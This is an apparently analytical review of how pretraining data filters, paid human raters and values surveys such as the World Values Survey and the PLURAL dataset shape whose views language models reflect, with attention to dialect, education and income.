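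The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were companies imitating AAL on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this is weak evidence because their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance.

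C4 comes with and without a blocklist, which deletes any page containing a listed offensive word. By Deas and colleagues' count, the blocklist removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled African American Language (AAL). It also changes which AAL features remain, making the "he running" construction much less prominent. They suggest that this loss may affect speakers from different regions and classes unevenly, such as Southern or working-class speakers.

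Finally, they tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAL and mainstream documents from RedPajama-v2. The filters included language detectors, toxicity detectors and quality classifiers, including those used to build the popular corpora FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Thirteen of the 16 gave AAL lower scores. Oddly, two of the three exceptions had been trained to recognise Wikipedia. Length may account for some of the gap, because the mainstream documents were about 50% longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that longer pages score higher on nearly all the filters they tested.

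Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep AAL from transcripts of natural conversation than from tweets or lyrics, but this helps little because the web has very few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

### Filters in recent corpora

Newer filters often look for educational value instead of a resemblance to Wikipedia. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a Meta language model score sample pages from 0 to 5 on this quality. A much smaller model learned to imitate those scores and then rated the whole corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that filtering by these ratings reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The reference set for DCLM's classifier consists of example instructions with answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *GneissWeb* (Emami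 Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering in recent corpora of this type removes around 90% of the data. The GneissWeb corpus combines several milder filters, including one for readability, and keeps about two thirds.

Some developers now also repeat the pages they rate highest. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes sorting web pages into 24 topics, and then into 20 quality tiers within each topic, so that developers can adjust how much of each goes into training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports using the same approach to set how often pages from each tier appear in training. This gives extra weight to pages that a classifier scored highly, not to groups that the sample missed. If the classifier favours educated writers, repetition increases their advantage. By contrast, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports applying DCLM's classifier with a very low threshold, to remove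 only obvious noise.

In Deas and colleagues' data, African American Language makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset that Hugging Face made from it. The educational filter therefore seems to cut the share by a factor of about 30. Part of that drop is intended, since the filter is meant to remove text that isn't educational, such as song lyrics and forum chat.

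Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran a more direct test in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, using a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the usual pass mark of 3, 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. The rewriting may have accidentally altered some content, but the experiment strongly suggests that people who know how to write like an encyclopedia have an advantage even when they have nothing more to teach.

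A filter can also select text by the education level of its intended reader. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that a filter for educational value largely removed pages at preschool and primary school level. This suggests that plain writing is at some risk of removal, but it doesn't show whose writing is removed, because a highly educated author can write an easy page.

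None of these studies measures the income or schooling of the people who wrote the web text. In their 2026 review of the field, Ziems and colleagues still cite the school newspaper study and *AboutMe* as the evidence on whom quality filters exclude. Nobody seems to have repeated the school newspaper study with the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier, although both are public.

Research on filters for harmful content has the same gap. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, caught 61% of these sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in it. But the study looked at who the sentences mention, not who wrote them, and it leaves socioeconomic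 status to future work.

### Better test scores and unknown effects on values

Developers filter web text because doing so usually produces more capable models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly filtered data, and the models' accuracy on a set of school science questions generally rose. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that models trained on their filtered corpus beat models trained on FineWeb by 2.73 percentage points across 11 common tests. A developer who stopped filtering in order to be fairer could end up with a worse model for everyone, including the people whose writing the filters had removed.

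The gains depend on the test, though. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of academic knowledge and DCLM on tests of common sense, and that a 60:40 mixture kept most of both advantages. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with a less selective corpus on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. FineWeb-Edu improved accuracy by 5.0 points in a model with 240 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) but reduced it by 4.4 points in a model with a billion. Developers who choose filters by test scores will also tend to choose ones that keep text resembling the tests. Deas and colleagues point out that the standard tests are unlikely to contain any AAL, so filtering it out would not lower a model's scores.

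Nait Saada and colleagues also found that filtering doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the reference text. They conclude that it helps mainly by removing bad pages. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit from a light filter that removes junk and keeps amateur writing. Their experiments didn't test that, and accuracy on the science questions often kept improving as the filter got stricter.

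How this selection affects a model's values is less clear. The school newspaper study shows that articles from poorer and more rural areas score lower, but not that they express different values. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, which hints that they might. Even if the views differ, a model could still learn the missing ones from other pages, because a rural student's opinion on guns or religion may be common elsewhere on the web. Gururangan and colleagues list some known failings of GPT-3, such as its use of stereotypes, that would be consistent with training on text by a narrow set of people, but they leave the causal link to future work.

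If a finished model disagrees with poorer people, the cause could be the filter, the lack of poorer writers online or something later in training. A proper test would train two models on the same crawl, changing only the filter, and compare their answers to questions about right and wrong. The studies of dialect and occupation examine only the text, not models trained on it. Any difference such a test found might not last, because developers later train their models on the preferences of a different group of people, the raters.

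## The paid raters who judge model answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually open account of the raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers from best to worst and judged the finished models.

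With so few raters, each had a lot of influence. The training data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. If 40 people shared the work evenly, each handled about 825 prompts and supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI used only one contractor for each of most comparisons, so the data seldom shows where a second person would have disagreed.

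### How OpenAI chose its contractors

Candidates took a screening test in four parts. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and they ranked model answers. The researchers checked how often these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also replied to some delicate prompts, and the researchers marked the replies out of 7. In the last part, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and a mark of 6 out of 7, but their final choice was subjective.

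OpenAI included the last question because it wanted a team that could recognise offence against many groups, and for legal reasons it couldn't hire people by their demographics. The question is a weak substitute for demographic hiring, since people can feel comfortable judging what offends a group they know little about. The first two parts tend to make the team less varied. A candidate who saw nothing sensitive in a crude joke that the researchers had flagged would lose marks, whether the cause was carelessness or a different upbringing.

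OpenAI then sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and the other two had finished high school. Fourteen were under 35, and nobody was 65 or over. Half were men. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, with one person from each of seven other countries.

Of the 19 raters who answered the survey, 17 had degrees, a far higher proportion than in any country. Nonresponse was a serious problem, but even if the team numbered exactly 40 and none of the other 21 had a degree, graduates would still have made up 43% of it. The published results don't include income, and although 17 of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, we can't infer from this how well off they were.

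Volunteers can be an even narrower group than contractors. OpenAssistant had more than 300 times as many volunteers as OpenAI had contractors, but the volunteers were overwhelmingly male. An employer can choose whom to hire, whereas a project open to anyone gets people who already like the idea of building a chatbot. Some later datasets, such as PRISM, recruited for a wider range of backgrounds.

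### OpenAI's answer to "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues say their models reflect the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and the OpenAI customers who wrote most of the prompts. These customers weren't typical even of people who use language models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

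The researchers' influence is clearest in a change they made to the instructions. While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their own opinion of either. The training data therefore reflects what the contractors thought OpenAI wanted as well as their own views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the context of a paid job also affected the preferences they collected.

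The InstructGPT researchers checked whether the model suited people other than the contractors who had trained it. They hired a second group from the same two suppliers, without the screening test, and asked them to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. The second group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%). The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

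This is decent evidence that the screening and the quirks of individual contractors made little difference to the overall result, but much weaker evidence about the wider public. The second group had also signed up with Upwork or Scale AI, and GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often failed to follow instructions. Most of the prompts also weren't about values. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, and people who disagree about abortion may well agree on which story is better.

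The averages could also hide disagreement on the few prompts where values did matter. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, ratings from members of that group should perhaps get more weight. That requires knowing which raters belong to the group, which an anonymous survey doesn't allow.

### What published papers report about their raters

Most later researchers have disclosed less than OpenAI did. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

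One review found that 91% of the papers it covered did not say which group's values they had in mind, and 79% never defined or described values. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100, with OpenAssistant the one big exception. Some papers had no raters of their own because they tested a new training method on somebody else's dataset, but they still adopted the preferences of the people who made it.

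The readers often disagreed about how to answer the questions, so the exact percentages need some caution. Simple agreement can make readers look more consistent than they are. Suppose that two readers each answer "no group named" for 91% of papers, but choose those papers at random. They will still agree 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

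Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The readers agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it referred to, but kappa was only 0.30. They agreed 64% of the time on the size of the rater pool, with a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85%, but the figures for their individual questions average about 70%. They later discussed many, but not all, of the disagreements.

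The 91% figure is high enough that a large majority of papers would still name no group even if the readers had got one in five wrong, all in the same direction. Another of their figures is inconsistent with the sample size. They state that 77% of papers with human raters didn't give the size of the pool. The 29 papers that did would then be the other 23%, which implies about 126 papers with human raters, but the sample had only 94 papers. The count of 29 is safer to use, although it also depends on the question that produced a kappa of 0.06.

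*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger body of work, covering 1,603 papers with 2,667 separate rating tasks. The papers appeared from 2018 to 2025 in the main conferences and one journal in natural language processing (the field that studies how computers handle human language), and all mentioned human raters in the title or abstract. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and recorded which of 26 details the paper reported. To check the model, 12 researchers reviewed 72 tasks by hand and agreed on the right answers. The model matched those answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two of the researchers had matched each other before discussing them.

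These are the reporting rates for the raters' backgrounds. The rates below language proficiency come from adding the study's counts for earlier and later years.

| Detail about the raters | Tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited them | 90.4% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Education | between 7.8% and 39.9% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
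| Age | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

A paper needed only to identify a source such as "crowdworkers" or "students" to count toward the 90.4%, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Education has a range because Gemini was instructed to record it as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts, even if the paper never mentioned a degree. Up to 855 of the 1,064 tasks that count as reporting education may do so only because of this rule. Income and social class aren't among the 26 details, so the audit can't show how often papers reported them.

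Reporting on raters has improved from a very low level. Papers gave the raters' ages for 0.8% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 7.3% in 2022–2025. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and humour, where a rater's background is most likely to matter, described their raters' languages only slightly more often than other papers. In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors to consider these details, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards.

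Only about 350 of the 2,667 tasks asked raters to compare or rank things, and many of the others, such as marking the names in a sentence, have little to do with values. The audit therefore describes practice in a research field, not at the companies that train chatbots. Its search terms also favoured papers that emphasise their human raters, so the true reporting rates could be lower. Some researchers may deliberately leave out details about their raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive personal details that a study doesn't need, and in a team of five, a rater described as a Zimbabwean woman in her fifties can be identified.

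### Low-paid data workers and hired professionals

In the same counts, anonymous crowdworkers did 46.7% of the rating tasks in 2018–2021 and 25.0% in 2022–2025. The share done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

AI companies have also been hiring specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes firms, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that recruit lawyers, programmers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Rates can reach $150 an hour or more. Many of the recruits have been laid off or can't find enough work in their field, and some have recently finished advanced degrees. Others do the work in the evenings after a full-time job.

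The top rate of $150 an hour is a poor guide to what most contractors earn. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, less than an hour's work at the top rate, so most contractors either work very little on a typical day or earn far less than $150 an hour.

At the other end of the market, the Communications Workers of America, working with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and conducted 15 interviews for its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting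 for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting.

These figures may overstate the hardship, because a union looking into exploitation probably hears more from workers with a grievance. The survey also covers data work besides comparing chatbot answers, such as rating Google's search results. Even so, it shows that some people who train and test AI systems are poor by American standards, which complicates the idea that value data always leaves poorer people out.

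Having poor people among the raters doesn't guarantee that their values reach the model, though. A laid-off journalist earning $15 an hour may have much the same outlook as before the layoff, and little in common with somebody who left school at 15. Working conditions matter too. More than half of the surveyed workers with a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked proper training. Choices made in a hurry by someone who needs the next task are not good evidence of what that person believes.

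It is very hard for outsiders to tell how much of a current model's preference data came from lawyers paid $150 an hour and how much from search raters paid $15. Chalkidis found that developers have published very little about their raters since 2023. Developers may not know much about these workers themselves, because they often hire them through several layers of contractors. The workers could describe themselves, but the Communications Workers of America reports that they sign restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The public has a table of degrees and nationalities for 19 people who worked on a model from 2022, but nothing comparable for the far larger workforce behind its successors.

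### When raters need to be a cross-section of the public

Whether any of this is a problem depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extension of the designers' judgement, evidence or authority. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks, which makes four cases:

| What the raters do | Who should do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
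| Give evidence of a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Give evidence of a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative pool | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

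Under this scheme, lawyers should check legal answers and doctors should check medical ones. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. So on a question that most people get wrong, adding more members of the public makes the result worse, and a few experts are better than a large cross-section. The theorem gives less support for relying on experts if they all trained at similar universities and share the same blind spots, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

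Coyne argues that a varied pool of raters matters more than a proportional one for identifying what might hurt people. People in a particular situation often notice harms that others miss, and strict proportionality can leave them out. For example, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot's advice on debt could harm people in debt should deliberately recruit some of them, even if this overrepresents them.

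Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, in which raters stand in for the developers, because OpenAI chose contractors who agreed with its researchers and openly admitted that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. On that reading, complaints that the 40 contractors were too young or too educated are misdirected, because the backgrounds of OpenAI's staff mattered most.

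Coyne faults OpenAI for also asking candidates which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech for, since this treats the candidates as independent sources of evidence. That seems a little harsh, because he allows that designers may want raters to follow a community's standards rather than the designers' own, and Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But if that was the aim, agreement with the researchers was a poor way to choose raters.

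In a 2022 project, Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and it didn't remove workers for disagreeing with the researchers.

The case for recruiting a cross-section of the public is strongest when raters act as an authority, but a paid contractor may seem unable to have authority over the company that pays them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that organisations often give power to bodies they set up themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. That works only if the company then doesn't interfere. Coyne considers it inconsistent to claim that raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the designers. A worker who could lose access to tasks for giving unexpected answers doesn't have a juror's independence, even if the pool of raters is representative.

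There are also reasons to let the designers decide some things. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and if its staff make the decisions, it is clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. A company that calls its raters the voice of the public while quietly keeping control can shift some of that blame onto people who had little say. But leaving politically disputed questions to a few employees is elitist, which is why Coyne prefers a representative body for those. His election example shows a danger in that too, because who won is a matter of fact, and a representative panel could vote to stop a chatbot from stating it if the majority dislikes the result.

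Many real prompts mix the roles. If someone asks a chatbot how to invest their savings, an investment banker can check the arithmetic and the tax rules. But the answer might also suggest how much risk to take, or whether to help a struggling relative before saving for retirement, and the banker has no special expertise on those points. A single overall ranking merges the banker's professional knowledge with their attitude to money, and the reward model can't separate them. Coyne proposes collecting a separate rating for each quality from a suitable pool, so that bankers would rate the answer's accuracy and a broader group would rate its priorities. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each rating counts. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same choice between the designers, the experts and the public.

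## The World Values Survey and the PLURAL dataset

A developer who wants the views of a broader group than its own contractors could start with social scientists' existing surveys of public values. The European Values Study began in 1981 and inspired the World Values Survey. Kizilova reports in *World Values Survey Wave 7* that the latter has run national surveys in over 100 countries.

Respondents say how important family, work and leisure are in their lives. They also say which qualities children should learn, such as independence or obedience, and whether employers should favour nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

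Researchers often summarise the answers on two dimensions popularised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. *Can education change the world* defines traditional values as emphasising authority, religion and family, and secular-rational values as giving priority to freedom. It defines survival values as putting economic and physical security first, and self-expression values as putting individuality, wellbeing and quality of life first. Each country is plotted on a map with these two axes, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also uses to present Community Alignment, a preference dataset. If poverty makes people worry more about security, a survey that misses poor people will place a country too close to the self-expression end.

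### National samples and face-to-face interviews

The World Values Survey prefers a full probability sample of adults, in which everyone in the target population has a known chance of selection, according to the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Where a country keeps a register of residents, as Denmark does, the team can draw names from it at random. Elsewhere, teams usually work in stages, choosing districts, then households, then one adult in each household. In Guatemala, for example, the team interviewed 1,200 adults across all 22 departments, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Guatemala*. The standard target was an effective sample of 1,200, but the World Values Survey required 1,500 in large countries such as China and the United States.

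Most teams send interviewers to people's homes, so respondents don't need an internet connection. Interviewers can read the questions aloud to people who can't read, and explain confusing ones. *The European Values Study 2017* (Luijkx, Jónsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) reports that Finns who filled in a paper questionnaire left 12.5% of the questions unanswered, compared with 2.3% in face-to-face interviews. Finns who answered online skipped only 0.7%, but they had chosen to do the survey that way. However, people may give an interviewer whatever answer sounds respectable.

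Some countries don't use interviewers. The New Zealand team mailed questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, according to *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, so anyone who couldn't read would have needed help to answer.

### Who the surveys miss

Each national team decides whom to leave out. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* states that the Russian team left out prisons, military settlements and hospitals. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that the team there left out Jeju Island because it had less than 1% of the population. The Lebanese team had a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households, or 92%. The missing 8% weren't random, since *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* places them in Beirut's southern suburbs and part of the south.

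The World Values Survey's selection rules probably excluded many migrant workers in Myanmar. According to its *Wave 7* report on the country, interviewers spoke only to permanent household members, which ruled out boarders, and people who worked away counted as permanent only if they came home at least once a week. A labourer who boards in the city and goes home once a month could therefore not be selected in either place.

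Nonresponse is a bigger problem in rich countries. Luijkx and colleagues compared the European Values Study's samples with population figures in six countries. These are the results for face-to-face interviews:

| Country | Response rate | Tertiary education, sample | Tertiary education, population | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 50.6% | 49.6% | 31.8% | 17.8 |
| Netherlands | 47.8% | 39.8% | 29.1% | 10.7 |
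| Germany | 28.0% | 34.8% | 24.3% | 10.5 |
| Iceland | 41.0% | 43.7% | 33.5% | 10.2 |
| Finland | 27.2% | 36.9% | 31.7% | 5.2 |
| Switzerland | 50.6% | 36.7% | 35.1% | 1.6 |

All six samples overrepresented people with tertiary education, although the Swiss gap is small enough to be chance. The response rate is a poor guide to the size of the gap, since Denmark had the largest gap and Switzerland the smallest at the same response rate. In five of the six countries, the gap was wider among people who answered online or on paper, which suggests that interviewers help to reach people with less schooling.

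Comparisons like this can mislead. If a team interviews one adult per household, a person living alone is twice as likely to take part as a person living with one other adult, and researchers need design weights to correct for that. Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska found that most cross-national datasets lack such weights, which severely limits comparisons with outside figures. The problem is smaller here because all six teams drew their face-to-face samples from registers of individuals. Some of the gap could still come from surveys and statistical offices classifying the same qualification differently.

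The surveys correct for education afterwards by weighting the responses. In Germany, people with no more than lower secondary schooling were 18.7% of the population but 11.5% of the face-to-face sample, so weighting would count each of these respondents as about 1.6 people. People who refused to take part may still think differently from those who agreed, and Luijkx and colleagues warn that refusal may be linked to trust, which the survey measures.

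The American sample shows that correcting for education doesn't automatically correct for income. The team used a standing panel whose members answer online or by phone. About 34% of the households it approached had joined the panel, 95% of those had stayed, and 48% of the members invited to this survey completed it, for an overall response rate of 15.7%. The project report, *World Values Survey* (2017), compares the 2,596 respondents with official figures:

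| Group | Sample | After weighting | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39.1% | 30.4% | 30.7% |
| Did not finish high school | 5.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 25.6% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| Household income of $125,000 or more | 11.4% | 11.9% | 22.2% |

Weighting corrected the education figures almost exactly but left the income figures about as wrong as before. The sample had too many graduates, but it also had too many people on low incomes and only half as many rich people as it should have had, so a survey with too many graduates does not necessarily have too few poor people.

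According to a note in *Interviewer instructions* on the 1981 and 1990 surveys, most samples had too many highly educated people, but the 1990 Italian sample had far too few.

Even a perfect sample can produce misleading answers if people understand the questions differently. Kizilova lists cross-cultural measurement among the survey's methodological challenges. For example, a question about whether bribery is ever justifiable might make a banker think of a corrupt minister and a street trader think of the small payment that stops the police from confiscating the stall. The trader might then give a more forgiving answer than the banker even if they agree about both cases. Translation adds to the problem. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people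 speak as their first language. Members of a smaller language group may therefore have to answer in their second language.

### GlobalOpinionQA and national averages

Researchers first used these surveys to test language models, not to train them. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The researchers compared the probability an Anthropic model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it.

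Their similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence that Beelen and colleagues used for newspapers. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If all the other respondents chose democracy, the model's similarity score would be about 0.55 for Americans and 0.22 for Russians. Averaged over all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

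The model's answers moved closer to a country's when the team asked it how someone from that country would respond, but it sometimes exaggerated that country's views. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave that option a probability of 73.9%. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method also simplifies, because a national average hides the variation within a country.

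### How PLURAL turns a survey answer into preference data

The usual training methods need choices between chatbot responses, so they can't use survey answers directly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converts survey answers into such choices. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories.

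They first sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. This excluded questions about perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, and personal matters, such as how often someone attends religious services. This choice makes sense for data about advice, but it removes some of the religious content that distinguishes traditional from secular-rational societies.

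They then chose 20 countries and sampled 100 respondents from each to match the weighted national shares of sex, age and education. For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It wrote five triplets, each with a request for advice, a preferred reply that fitted the person's answers and a rejected reply that didn't. A second prompt expanded both replies into full chatbot answers.

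One published example comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with lower secondary education. In the scenario, her co-workers want to hold an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month at their factory. The preferred reply tells her not to join, because she could lose her job, and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. The rejected reply encourages her to organise with her co-workers.

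She had presumably answered in the survey that she wouldn't join an unofficial strike, but the language model added the factory, the accidents and the reasons. She might object to unofficial strikes on principle, or she might have been thinking of a strike over pay and might well join one over dangerous machinery. The prompt also instructs the model to "take sides" and argue strongly, which can turn a mild opinion into a firm one.

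Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey questions and to the direction of the person's answers. This is reassuring about the direction, but nobody can check the reasons behind the answers, because the survey didn't record them.

PLURAL's reported size is roughly 500,000 triplets, but its design implies 410,000, based on 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five triplets per person for each group. The training sets for individual countries, which have 17,400 to 18,884 triplets after some filtering, also fit the lower figure.

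### What happens to education and income

Education affects which respondents PLURAL includes and the profile given to the language model. Matching the German population, for instance, would require about 19 of the 100 Germans to have no more than lower secondary education, and each would supply as many triplets as a graduate. The dataset can therefore include people who would be very unlikely to join an online rating study, such as an Indian man over 60 who didn't finish primary school.

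Income has a much weaker influence. Agarwal and colleagues didn't use it to select respondents, and the published example profiles give sex, age, education and town size, but not income. Income can still affect the triplets through respondents' answers, but a researcher can't assume that the 100 people have the right mix of rich and poor. In the United States, one of the 20 countries, the weights that set the target shares don't correct the shortage of rich people.

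The Indian man's example also shows how a profile can produce a stereotype. In his scenario, he is a rice farmer whose family has worked the land in their village for generations, and he asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. His profile doesn't mention farming and places him in a town of 100,000 to 500,000 people. The language model may have made him a villager because the profile describes an old Indian man with little schooling. His preferred reply, which favours saving water for the good of society, may still match what he told the survey.

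Everyone in PLURAL asks questions in fluent English, including people with little schooling. Agarwal and colleagues used one language so that differences between countries would reflect values more than wording. The data therefore doesn't train a model to understand how someone with little schooling would actually ask for advice.

### Testing the data and the trained models

To check whether the synthetic replies preserved national differences, Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the synthetic replies, compared with 20% for random guessing. Differences between people in the same country were also about as large in the synthetic replies as in the survey.

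The classifier might have learned the language model's own associations with each country, since the model was given every respondent's country. A test using India suggests the survey answers do matter. The team made a comparison dataset by giving the same pipeline invented Indian personas instead of real respondents. Training on about 5,000 triplets from this dataset reduced a model's error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number from PLURAL.

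This error measures distance from the results of GLOBE, a study that scored societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far they reward individual performance. The team trained a separate version of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, for each of five countries. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each version then answered 900 dilemmas, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between model and country over the nine dimensions:

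error = (1/9) Σ |model's score − country's score|

For India, training on the full PLURAL data reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943 (27.7%), the largest improvement of the five. Japan had the smallest, at 15.7%. Just telling the model which country the user was from reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%.

GLOBE's scores come from more than 17,300 middle managers. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately included people with little schooling, but they measured success by how closely the model resembled managers, which they list as a limitation. The 27.7% figure therefore doesn't measure whether the model became better at representing poorer or less-educated Indians.

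The remaining error is also large. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, so the Indian model is still almost twice as far from India as these countries typically are from each other. Some of that distance may arise because GLOBE surveyed managers while an AI judge scored the model. But the five trained models also remained alike, differing by only 0.089 on average, or 18% of the difference between the real countries. A simpler training method that used only the preferred replies raised this to 30%, so the training method, rather than the data, seems to have caused much of the loss of variation between countries.

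Finally, the team asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They recruited these evaluators through Prolific, a website for paid online studies:

| Country | Evaluators | Men | Under 30 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68 | 53 | 52 | 0 |
| Brazil | 75 | 57 | 41 | 0 |
| Japan | 33 | 20 | 3 | 6 |

The estimated probability of preferring the PLURAL version to the original model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. The estimated probability of preferring it to a model trained on Community Alignment was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. The team used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

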